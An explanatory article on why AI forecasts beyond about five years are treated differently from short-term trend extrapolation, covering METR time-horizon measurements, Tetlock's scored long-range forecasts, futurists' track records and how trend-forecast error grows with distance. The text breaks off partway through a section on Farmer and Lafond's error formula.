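# AI forecasts beyond five years, and why they are treated differently from short-term trend extrapolation

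## Short-range and long-range AI forecasts, and where the five-year line comes from

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do at some later date and how this will affect the economy and society. Forecasters use two broad kinds of method. Statistical methods start from measurements, such as test scores or the computing power used to train a system, while judgmental methods collect people's opinions through surveys, prediction markets or forecasting tournaments. Which kind is more common depends a good deal on the *forecast distance*, the number of years between making a forecast and the date it is about. For one to five years ahead, forecasters readily extend a measured trend. Beyond that, many change method, give much wider ranges or decline to name a date.

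Long-range forecasters are mostly interested in *transformative AI*, which would change the economy or society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, or in *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which would match or beat skilled humans across most cognitive work. Nobody has a series of past measurements for either, so forecasters who want to extrapolate a trend have to use one from something narrower.

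*Trend extrapolation* means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it to later dates. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) call it the simplest forecasting technique and still one of the most valuable. They think the hard part is finding an indicator that has enough data and is relevant to something decision makers care about. Since 2025, much AI forecasting has relied on one such indicator, the METR time horizon.

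### How METR measures the time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR measures the difficulty of a task by the time a skilled human needs for it, and then finds how difficult a task each AI model can manage. The researchers put together 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a human a few seconds. One of the eight-hour tasks is to achieve a thirtyfold speed-up of a program that tests trading strategies on past data. Human professionals with about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. AI agents then tried each task about eight times, and software scored the results.

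For each model the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to its successes and failures:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here *t* is the time a task takes a human, *p* is the probability that the model completes it, and β sets how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and zero into one half. When *t* equals *h*, the inner bracket is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon, read from the same curve, was four to six times shorter.

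A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human expert, not how long the AI works. An AI agent is typically several times faster than a human on tasks it completes. The 50% is a success rate across tasks of a given length, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running list of results, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

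On a logarithmic scale, the horizons of successive leading models fall close to a straight line against their release dates, which means they have a roughly constant *doubling time*. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and its o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes, an increase of between eleven and twelve doublings in about six years. The fitted line gives a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The two endpoints alone suggest a slightly faster pace because o3 sits above the line. To extrapolate, a forecaster takes the latest horizon *H*₀ and the doubling time *D*, and computes the horizon after a time *T* as *H*₀ × 2^(*T*/*D*).

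Kwa and colleagues already suspected that the pace had picked up in 2024. METR (2026) revisited the question in January, after expanding the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimating 14 models. The doubling times, in days, were as follows.

| Models released | Original 170 tasks | Revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 (older estimates for models before 2023) |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
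| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

A doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year, and one of 89 days multiplies it by about 17. Growth speeds up on both sets of tasks, but the size of the speedup depends on the tasks. The revised set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper even though the models did not change.

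The slope is still more reliable than the individual points. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reason, which Kwa and colleagues had already given, is that a batch of unusually easy tasks raises every model's horizon together, which shifts the whole line without changing its slope. The doubling time itself could be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger humans, a possible bias that remains untested.

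### One year ahead and fifteen years ahead

In January 2026 the longest horizon METR had measured belonged to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729. The METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes using it to forecast the longest horizon at the end of the year. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, so five hours should become somewhat under 20. Because the recent pace might be faster, Cotra raised the median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. Within weeks METR put Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, at about 12 hours. By 5 March Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. (The interval on those 12 hours ran from 5.3 to 66, so nobody should lean hard on the exact number.)

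Cotra made that forecast under favorable conditions. She knew the starting value and the past rate, METR had already defined the measure, and she mainly assumed that the rate would hold or rise slightly for twelve months. Within seven weeks it was clear that the forecast was probably wrong, and the next one could start from a better rate.

AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* calculates where the same trend would lead by 2040. It starts from the models of early 2025, which could complete 15-minute coding tasks 80% of the time. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, AI would reach day-long tasks in 2028, week-long tasks in 2030, year-long tasks around 2035 and tasks as long as a human lifetime around 2040. That would take about twenty doublings, while the whole record from GPT-2 to o3 contains fewer than twelve.

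Even if AI reached a lifetime-long horizon, that would be a result on tests, and forecasters would still have to decide which horizon counts as transformative. METR chose one month, or 167 working hours, partly because new employees start to create value for their employer at about that point. On the long-run trend, AI would reach a one-month horizon around 2030 and a lifetime-long one around 2040, so the choice of threshold alone moves the date by about ten years. One AI Futures Project forecaster allowed for a required horizon of 1,200 years, because METR's tests might be a poor proxy for real work.

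To predict AI's effects from its abilities, a forecaster must also assume that skill at self-contained software tasks carries over to the rest of the economy's work, and that firms and governments will put the systems to use fast enough to matter by the stated date. The horizon data are not evidence for or against either assumption. Long-range forecasts are also slow to check. A claim made in 2026 about 2045 may go unscored for nineteen years, and people may then still disagree over whether the change was on the scale of the industrial revolution.

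The trend is more useful at long range than this list of assumptions suggests. As METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* points out, when growth is steep, even large measurement errors change the forecast arrival dates relatively little. If the tests overstated AI ability so much that every measured horizon were ten times too long, reaching any given level would take 3.3 extra doublings. At seven months per doubling, that would delay arrival by about two years, provided the growth rate holds.

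### Where the five-year line comes from

Some forecasts can be corrected within weeks and others can't be checked for two decades, and people often draw the line between short-range and long-range at five years. An early example of this line in AI comes from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who asked a panel of forecasting specialists which questions the field should work on. On a scale of 1 to 5, the panel rated the question of how effective long-term forecasting of AI progress can be at 4.1 for importance and only 2.13 for feasibility, against averages of 3.83 and 3.35. The panel was not given a definition of "long-term", but Gruetzemacher and colleagues defined it in a footnote as anything beyond five years, with near-term as less than two years and mid-term as two to five.

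In the same passage, they attribute to Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner the suggestion that geopolitical forecasts reach a limit at roughly five years. Tetlock and Gardner's book on forecasting draws on Tetlock's long study of the accuracy of political predictions. They also give a counterexample from the 1960s, when Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, tracked several features of computer chips and found that the number of transistors per chip followed a neat curve. This pattern, which became known as Moore's law, remained a strong guide to the industry's progress for nearly 50 years.

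Moore's law is a slightly awkward counterexample because the Semiconductor Industry Association adopted it in a formal roadmap, so companies were partly working to a schedule that the forecast had helped to set. Most trends get no such help. Moore's law still shows that five years is not a general limit for forecasting technology. Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that the kind of question may also matter. For example, it is probably easier to forecast whether the United States will still be a nation in ten years than whether a particular senator will be its president.

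Some more recent work puts the line at 2030. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) estimates how many AI systems with traits such as stable goals and a personality will exist between now and 2050. Writing late in 2025, Shiller would extend current trends to 2030 "without too much doubt" but calls the years after that "increasingly murky". Shiller reasons that five years leaves little time to change industrial plans and carry out new ones, and that social norms shift slowly. Uncertainty then compounds, since 2035 will depend on how 2030 turned out and 2040 on how 2035 did. Shiller grants that AGI could upset even the figures for 2030, but thinks they might hold even if it arrived in 2027, because infrastructure and supply chains would still take time to build. METR's first extrapolation covers a similar period, with Kwa and colleagues expecting month-long horizons between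 mid-2028 and mid-2031, roughly three to six years after they published.

The choice of exactly five years is a convention. Tetlock and Gardner's remark was about geopolitics, the footnote is a definition, and Shiller's argument about slow-moving plans and institutions would support four years or seven about as well. The convention reflects the point at which plans already under way stop being much use to a forecaster, but that point differs by subject. If the line is fixed at 2030, the period it covers also shrinks each year, from five years for a forecast made in 2025 to little more than three for one made in December 2026.

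### Distance in time and distance beyond the data

A forecast can be long-range because it looks many years ahead, or because it concerns something unlike anything anyone has measured. Some AI forecasts for next year have much less evidence behind them than the forecast that the United States will still be a nation in ten years, which rests on two and a half centuries of experience.

METR's own tests show how soon the data can run out. In the January 2026 suite, METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. In May, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra's median forecast for December, 24 hours, was already above that limit. So within four months, a one-year forecast, about as short-range as AI forecasts get, was beyond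 what the tests could reliably measure. The month-long horizon is ten times as long as 16 hours. Yet it is fewer than four doublings from the 12 hours of February 2026, and at 131 days per doubling it would be reached by the middle of 2027.

METR has since updated its measurements. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and they add in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes far longer tasks than before, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. The update also includes work that calls for judgement, where the models did worse. When the models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, the staff considered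 none of them useful, and the models fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments. This is partly because developers have improved models' coding and mathematics by having a computer check each answer, which is much harder to do for tasks such as choosing a new research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to show.

Suppose someone forecasts that by 2028, about two years from now, AI will choose research directions as well as leading scientists do. There is no established series of measurements of that ability to extrapolate from, so the forecaster has to rely on judgement, comparison with other cases, or the assumption that progress on checkable tasks will carry over, much as they would in a forecast for 2045.

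The same goes for forecasts that put transformative AI inside the five-year line. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported in November that the most extreme fears of rogue superintelligence, which people in AI safety once placed perhaps a decade away, now concern the next few years, and that many of the premises remain hotly contested. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, in 2027. His forecast is shorter-range than METR's original one about month-long tasks, but it needs nearly all the assumptions of a claim about the 2040s. Its main advantage over such a claim is that people will soon be able to check it.

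## Check how accurate past forecasts were over the same distance

Before trusting any method to forecast AI twenty years ahead, it makes sense to find past forecasts made about twenty years ahead, on subjects as close to AI as possible, and count how many came true. For a 2026 forecast about 2046, a useful comparison would be forecasts made in 2006 about 2026. Very few such forecasts exist in a form that anyone can score.

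In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker whose decisions often depend on guesses about the world ten or more years ahead, looked for past long-range forecasts to check. The ideal evidence would be an experiment that tries several methods on many long-range questions, but it would take at least ten years to give its first result. Old forecasts are available immediately, but most are unusable.

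Many past forecasts are too vague to check. One from 1964 predicted that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count, and the wording doesn't settle it. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is clear. Even exact forecasts can be hard to check decades later. One from 1980 predicted that 400 cities would have passed a million people by 2000. The available sources had figures for some years but not for 2000.

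Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities. If half of someone's predictions come true, that is a good result if they were 50% sure of each and a bad one if they were 90% sure. Most exercises also lacked a *baseline*, a simple rival method such as assuming that nothing will change, so a high score might only mean that the questions were easy. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, the people behind even the most famous long-range studies never went back to check them. The remaining evidence is mostly anecdotal, with supporters of long-range forecasting listing old predictions that look prescient and skeptics listing failures.

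A usable record needs forecasts that were collected without regard to how they turned out, that include probabilities, and that can be compared with a baseline. Muehlhauser found no large and varied set of forecasts over ten years or more that met these requirements. Two projects by the psychologist Philip Tetlock came closest, but neither dealt much with long-range forecasts.

### Expert Political Judgment and the five-year misreading

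For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock asked specialists for probabilities on political and economic events inside and outside their own fields, mostly one, three or five years ahead. Specialists struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields. When forecasting changes of leader, policy and the economy, they also had trouble beating the *base rate*, which is how often that kind of event happens. They did better than random guessing, but their accuracy fell as they forecast further ahead, at a rate that depended on the region, the period and what they were forecasting.

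In *Superforecasting*, his 2015 book with Dan Gardner, Tetlock wrote that experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", which doesn't mean it reached chance. When Muehlhauser looked up the scores, the gap between short-term forecasts (one or two years) and long-term ones (mostly three to five) was smaller than he had assumed on first hearing the claim. People often cite Tetlock's research as proof that forecasting is hopeless beyond five years, partly because his wording suggests a limit there.

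*Expert Political Judgment* also had almost no evidence from beyond five years. Participants had answered some questions about 10 and 25 years ahead, but by 2005 only a few of the 10-year answers could be checked. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) state in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that the book did not show that forecasting beyond three or five years is futile, because it had no data directly on the question.

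### The forecasts of 1988 and 1997

By 2022 the 25-year forecasts could be checked against events, and Tetlock and colleagues scored them. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 had estimated the probability that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 participants also answered 40 questions about whether a country's borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. The sample included four specialists on nuclear proliferation in 1988 and eleven in 1997, as well as nine specialists on borders and secession.

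The researchers scored the answers mainly with the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. Always answering 0% scores the share of cases in which the event happened, so a baseline that always predicts no change is hard to beat when change is rare. A second baseline, even harder to beat, always gave the true base rate for that topic and distance, which nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997.

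| Topic and distance | Cases in which change happened | Brier score of the true base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

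Error grew with distance on both topics, by about 0.002 a year on nuclear weapons and 0.005 a year on borders. Because both rates are rounded, error on borders could have grown anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.7 times as fast. Distance and expertise together accounted for only about 5% of the variation in error, and the rest came from differences between questions.

Error grows over longer periods partly for reasons unrelated to skill. More borders change in 25 years than in five, and an event that most people thought unlikely adds a lot to the score when it happens. Comparing forecasts with the base-rate column allows for this. On borders, forecasters' error was about a third lower than the base rate's at 5 and 10 years but only about an eighth lower at 25, so by this measure they had lost most of their advantage. On nuclear weapons, the experts' error was lower by about two-thirds at 10 years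 and by half at 25, so they still had much of their advantage at 25 years.

For topics like these, then, five years was not a limit. Tetlock and colleagues also fitted a curve to the errors and extended it. Just after 50 years, border forecasts on that curve become no better than always answering 50%, while nuclear forecasts are still better than that after 100 years. But the curve extends a long way from only three forecast distances, and always answering 50% is easy to beat when three-quarters of the borders don't change.

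### Why expertise helped on only one topic

In forecasts over 25 years, the nuclear experts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that didn't, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. The experts' forecasts above 50% were also wrong less often, 23% of the time compared with 45% for non-experts. On borders, the specialists had no advantage. They gave an average of 37% to the borders that changed within 25 years, slightly less than the non-experts' 41%, and both groups gave 14% to those that stayed the same.

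Tetlock and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is the state of knowledge in the two fields. What a country needs to build a bomb follows from well-understood physics and engineering, and a specialist might get a long way with four questions:

- Does the country have an active weapons programme?
- Does it believe its existence is under threat?
- Could an alliance or treaty calm that fear?
- Could sanctions, force or aid make it give up?

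One participant in 1997 singled out India, Pakistan and North Korea on roughly these grounds, expecting the first two to declare their nuclear weapons soon and North Korea to need another five to ten years. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Political scientists have no evidence as solid for predicting when a province will break away. Another possible explanation is that the rushed conditions held the border specialists back, but the authors find this less convincing, since the same conditions should have hurt everyone.

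The nuclear experts still did better when the researchers restricted the comparison to hard cases, in one version to the three countries that actually went nuclear. This was meant to check whether the experts had been lucky, or had only needed to follow the news and rule out countries like Sweden and Brazil. But three countries is a small sample, and the data contain five positive outcomes over 25 years only because Pakistan and North Korea count twice, once for each year in which people gave forecasts.

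The researchers acknowledge the other weaknesses. The samples were small, and the test of expertise in 1988 was a single true-or-false question about the person's career. Participants spent about a minute on each country. They had to answer in steps of 10% and round down to zero if the true figure seemed closer to zero than to 10%, so 65% of all answers were zero. Most importantly, the researchers deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance, and the period turned out to be fairly calm. They describe the study as a way to start a conversation about better ones.

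A more general problem is that we see only one of the ways history could have gone. In 1997 the same people estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years. Proliferation experts said 5% and non-experts said 13%. Nobody used one, so the experts got better scores. If there had been a nuclear war in those ten years, the experts would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the non-experts. The true risk might have been high or negligible, and we can't tell which from the scores, because whoever gives a catastrophe the lowest probability scores best as long as it doesn't happen.

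The study also gives a simple way to check a long-range forecast for consistency. If the chance of an event is *f* in each period and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods is

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^T$$

If the risk is constant, a 10% chance per five years becomes 19% over ten years and 41% over 25. Most participants who started at 10% or more raised their later answers by less than this, probably because they stayed too close to their first number. The nuclear experts came closest to the constant-risk formula. Few people would accept a constant risk for AI, but a forecaster who gives 10% for the next five years and 15% for the next 25 should be able to explain why the risk falls sharply after the first five.

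### Why distant questions can look easier

Larger collections of forecasts exist, but mostly over short distances. The best known is from the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's later research on forecasting tournaments, which identified *superforecasters*, people who had been unusually accurate on mainly geopolitical questions. Most of the project's forecasts were for one to six months ahead. Muehlhauser describes an unpublished report from the project that measures roughly how often people were on the right side of 50%. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance, while superforecasters did much better than chance and about as well as they did at 125 days. Muehlhauser thinks this is at least compatible with superforecasters' accuracy falling fairly slowly over longer distances, but the project has no data to test that.

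Even within one year, part of the pattern may come from the form of the questions. The question "Will there be a coup by 31 December?" covers twelve months when asked in January but only a few weeks when asked in December, when people also know whether a coup has already happened that year. Their answers would get more accurate over the year even if their ability to see ahead stayed the same.

Comparing different questions creates a bigger problem, which appears in data from PredictionBook and Metaculus, two websites where hobbyists record forecasts. In 2021, the think tank Rethink Priorities analyzed 47,548 PredictionBook forecasts, including 1,369 made more than five years ahead. The average Brier score was 0.162 for forecasts of less than a year and 0.140 for those beyond five years. At face value, people predicted the distant future better than the near future.

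The most likely explanation is that the long-range and short-range forecasts were about different questions. Questions about ten years ahead tend to cover slow-moving things like population or climate, or dramatic events that probably won't happen. Questions about next month may cover an election too close to call. Within a single question, forecasts generally became more accurate as the answer drew nearer, as one would expect. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each group disappears or flips when the groups are combined.

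Rethink Priorities also calculated the score each set of forecasts would get if its probabilities were exactly right, so that, for example, 20% of the events rated at 20% happened. This ideal score improved from 0.138 for the nearest forecasts to 0.118 for the farthest, which is almost all of the improvement in the real scores. The distant forecasts were closer to 0% or 100%, and enough questions had lopsided answers for that to improve the scores.

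On Metaculus, scores did get slightly worse with distance, from 0.151 for forecasts of less than a year to 0.169 for the longest, but they come from only 798 questions, few of them long-range. On both sites, people overestimated the chance of events happening, and the bias grew with distance. A forecaster could reasonably take this as a warning about exciting claims for the 2040s, but applying a fixed discount would be a mistake because the size of the bias depends on which questions people chose to write.

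The 1988 and 1997 data largely avoid this problem because participants considered the same countries at all three distances. So the answers of 47 people are better evidence of how accuracy changes with distance than tens of thousands of forecasts on questions that anyone could write.

### Old forecasts about technology

Technology forecasts are closer to the subject of AI, and several researchers have scored collections of them. Muehlhauser's review lists work by Kott and Perconti (2018), Fye and colleagues (2013), and Albright (2002), who assessed *The Year 2000*, a book of predictions by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Muehlhauser judged that these studies all suffer from many of the problems he had described. Open Philanthropy then funded a follow-up study focused on long-range forecasts, Mullins (2018). Mullins treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen in about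 a certain year, which fits poorly with predictions such as the size of the US population in 2000. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the result.

One study in the review reported overall accuracy of 76%, and another reported 37%. Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, cites both figures and remarks that they are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were. A forecaster can get almost any hit rate by choosing the right questions. The economist Bryan Caplan, for example, had won 23 out of 23 public bets by 2022, mostly by betting against rash claims, but that method would never predict a large change until the change was nearly certain.

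Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether a poor record among past futurists was a good reason to dismiss long-range claims about AI. He commissioned the research firm Arb to score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they had thought a lot about future technology but were famous for their stories, so he couldn't be accused of selecting people for having been right. Arb gathered about a third of their non-fiction, extracted hundreds of predictions, and rated each for accuracy and difficulty. Among predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, Asimov and Clarke got about half right and Heinlein about 35%. Karnofsky found Asimov's correct predictions impressive but not Heinlein's, and concluded that the three were mediocre but not hopeless. He expects today's more careful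 work on AI to do better, since they were mostly guessing off the cuff.

Luu (2022), in *Futurist predictions*, judged a different group much more harshly. Luu, a software engineer, started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Several had made predictions too vague to score. Of the rest, Patrick Dixon had the highest accuracy at 10%, while Ray Kurzweil scored 7% and Michio Kaku 3%. Luu thought most of the futurists knew their subjects only superficially, forced everything into one or two big ideas, and didn't learn from their mistakes. Kurzweil, for instance, wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and would soon rise by more than a year annually. The actual gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and the gains were slowing.

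The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to because they mostly cover different people, with Kurzweil the exception. Supporters credit him with 86% accuracy, while the 7% is Luu's score for the Wikipedia list that one supporter cited as evidence. Karnofsky relied on two other assessments, which sorted Kurzweil's predictions into true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false and false. If "weakly true" counts as a success, as Karnofsky counted it, the record is mediocre to fine. Luu replies that any prediction not rated "true" is false when read as written.

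Individual marks are also open to dispute. A reader of Karnofsky's article pointed out that Arb had marked as incorrect Heinlein's 1949 claim that space travel would come much sooner than in fifty years, although people were in orbit by 1961. Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* used a language model to repeat part of the exercise on one Asimov article, and the model gave the same mark as Arb on seven of the ten predictions that matched Arb's. When markers disagree this often, we can't conclude much from the difference between a 35% record and a 50% one.

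The better forecasters in Luu's comparison all knew the technology in detail. The engineer Steve Yegge got about half of his 2004 predictions right, mostly over five to ten years, and Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s foresaw a good deal of how the internet would develop. But Luu picked these examples from memory, so they can't show how often experts succeed, and Steve Ballmer, who ran Microsoft, said in 2007 that the iPhone had no chance of winning significant market share. Luu also suspects that predicting whether a technological trend will continue is easier than answering Tetlock's kind of question, such as whether a revolution will break out. For example, in 1980 it wasn't very hard to guess that computers would keep getting smaller and faster.

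The consequences were much harder to predict. Dixon was roughly right that phone lines would get much cheaper, but he concluded that homes would have many of them, although he also expected mobile phones to spread quickly. *Futurism's Track Record*, an informal survey of older predictions, similarly suggests that futurists were far better at judging what would become technically possible than at judging when, and had little ability to foresee the social effects.

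### How far the record applies to AI

None of these forecasters had to predict anything quite like transformative AI, so the usefulness of their record depends on which of their questions one thinks it resembles. Whether AI developers will build a system that can do a month-long software task is somewhat like whether North Korea would build a bomb, because a few organisations with known resources are trying to do it and specialists can follow their progress. If Tetlock and colleagues are right about why expertise helped, a forecaster who knows the field well might keep some advantage on such a question for ten years or more. Whether AI will then transform the economy depends on politics, investment and public reaction, so it seems more like the border questions. Specialists had no advantage on those, and everyone's forecasts were only slightly better than the base rate after 25 years.

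The comparison is loose because engineers knew how to build a nuclear bomb decades before 1988, while nobody has established what building AGI requires. Scored forecasts about AI and tests of how well past trends in technology costs predicted later costs would be better evidence, but most of these cover shorter periods or narrower questions.

The nuclear-war forecasts point to a problem that more data of the same kind wouldn't fix. Anyone who said between 1956 and 1990 that AI would not transform the economy within 25 years was right, whether they understood the technology well or simply assumed that nothing big ever happens. These two kinds of forecaster will have the same record until one of them is wrong, so a long run of correct sceptical forecasts is weaker evidence against transformative AI in the 2040s than it appears. Enthusiasts' misses are also limited evidence. Kurzweil's errors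 on life expectancy are a good reason to distrust his method, but they are weak evidence about whether AI will still be improving in 2040.

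## Fit the trend and calculate how its error grows

A trend forecast is easier to test than a person's judgement because a researcher can pick a past year, hide the later data, extend the trend and compare the result with what happened. This test, called a *hindcast*, gives an answer immediately. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) ran thousands of hindcasts on the costs of 53 technologies. They also derived a formula for how large the errors should be at each forecast distance and checked it against the errors they found.

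The formula is useful for forecasting AI because it describes a favorable case, in which the underlying rate of progress never changes. Even then, the error grows quickly as the forecast reaches further ahead, especially when the forecaster has only a few years of data.

### Shocks that fade and shocks that accumulate

Farmer and Lafond start from a generalized form of Moore's law, in which the cost of a technology falls by roughly the same percentage every year. This trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but real costs deviate from it, so the forecaster has to decide what the deviations mean.

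One option is to treat the trend as a fixed line with noise around it:

$$y_t = y_0 + \mu t + e_t$$

Here *y* is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the yearly rate of change and *e* is the noise. Suppose a silicon shortage raises the price of solar panels to 20% above the trend line one year. In this model the shortage has no effect on the next year's price, so the best forecast for that year is back on the same trend line.

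The alternative is a *random walk with drift*, in which each year starts from wherever the last one ended:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Now the extra 20% stays in the price until later shocks happen to cancel it. After *t* years the cost has moved by μ*t* plus the sum of all the shocks. If the shocks are independent, they partly cancel, and their typical total grows in proportion to the square root of time. The total is about twice a typical one-year shock after four years and about four and a half times as large as one after twenty. If the cost instead varied around a fixed line with a known slope, the error would be no larger at twenty years than at one.

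AI time horizons probably contain both kinds of noise. If METR's tasks happen to suit one model, its measured horizon will be too long, but that error won't carry over to the next model. METR (2026) estimates that this kind of uncertainty has historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and is larger for recent models. A better training method has a lasting effect, because the developer keeps it, competitors may copy it, and the next improvement starts from the higher level. The random walk therefore seems the more natural description of actual progress, as opposed to errors in measuring it.

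Farmer and Lafond also found this method more accurate on average than a fixed line for forecasting technology costs, particularly over short horizons. In a follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Lafond, Bailey and colleagues compared costs with cumulative production for 51 products. In about half the cases, a standard diagnostic indicated that the close fit of a fixed line might be spurious.

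A close fit to a straight line can't settle whether AI progress follows a fixed trend or a random walk with drift. Kwa and colleagues report that a straight line on a logarithmic scale accounts for at least 96% of the variation in time horizons, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, rework the underlying estimates without disputing the exponential growth. But a random walk with a strong drift would also look much like a straight line over six years. If the trend is fixed, a model well above it is mostly luck and later models should fall back towards the line, whereas if progress is a random walk, forecasts should start from that model's level.

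### Two sources of error

The random walk forecast is the latest value plus the average yearly change multiplied by the number of years ahead. The forecast has two sources of error, which the error formula adds together.

Future shocks are one source of forecast error. Farmer and Lafond call their typical size *K*, the standard deviation of the yearly changes. When shocks are independent, their variances add up, so *t* years of shocks contribute *t* × *K*² to the expected squared error. This error would remain even if the forecaster knew the true rate perfectly.

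The other source of error is the estimated rate. The forecaster has only *m* past yearly changes to average, and shocks affected those too, so the rate has an expected squared error of *K*²/*m*. The forecaster applies the same rate every year, so its error adds up instead of canceling. After *t* years, the total error from this source is *t* times the error in the rate, and its expected square is *t*²*K*²/*m*.

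Past shocks tell the forecaster nothing about future ones, so the two contributions simply add to *K*²(*t* + *t*²/*m*). There is one more complication. The forecaster doesn't know *K* either and has to estimate it from the same few years, which calls for a correction that is large when *m* is small. The full formula, with error measured in units of one year's estimated noise, is

$$\text{expected squared error} = \frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(t+\frac{t^2}{m}\right)$$

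The formula works only when *m* is greater than 3. Five yearly changes, which take six years of observations, give a correction factor of 4/2, or 2. For a forecast ten years ahead, the term in brackets is 10 + 100/5 = 30, so the expected squared error is 2 × 30 = 60. The typical error is the square root of that, about 7.7 times one year's noise. The table gives the typical error at other distances in the same units.

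| Forecast distance | Future shocks only | 5 yearly changes of data | 15 yearly changes of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 years | 2.2 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 years | 3.2 | 7.7 | 4.4 |
| 20 years | 4.5 | 14 | 7.4 |

When the trend is fitted to five changes of data, the typical error is about nine times as large at twenty years as at one year. Future shocks alone would make it four and a half times as large. Tripling the data roughly halves the error at twenty years but reduces it by only about a quarter at one year, because a wrong rate adds little error over a single year.

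Suppose a technology's cost falls by about 10% a year, with yearly noise also of about 10%. Over twenty years, the trend implies a roughly sevenfold fall. With five yearly changes in the data, the typical error is 14 × 0.1, or 1.4 on the logarithmic scale, which is a factor of about four. A forecaster could be fairly confident that the technology will be cheaper in twenty years, but would have little idea whether it will cost half as much or a thirtieth as much.

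### How the formula did on 53 technologies

For the hindcasts, Farmer and Lafond used only the most recent six years of data each time, however long the record was. They then forecast every later year they could check. This produced 6,391 forecasts, up to twenty years ahead, for products including transistors, solar modules, polystyrene, beer and DNA sequencing.

The errors grew with distance in close to the way the formula implies, but they were too big. The squared errors were about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond put this down to correlation between one year's shock and the next. A year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another, so shocks reinforce each other more than independent ones would. They added a term that carries part of each shock into the following year:

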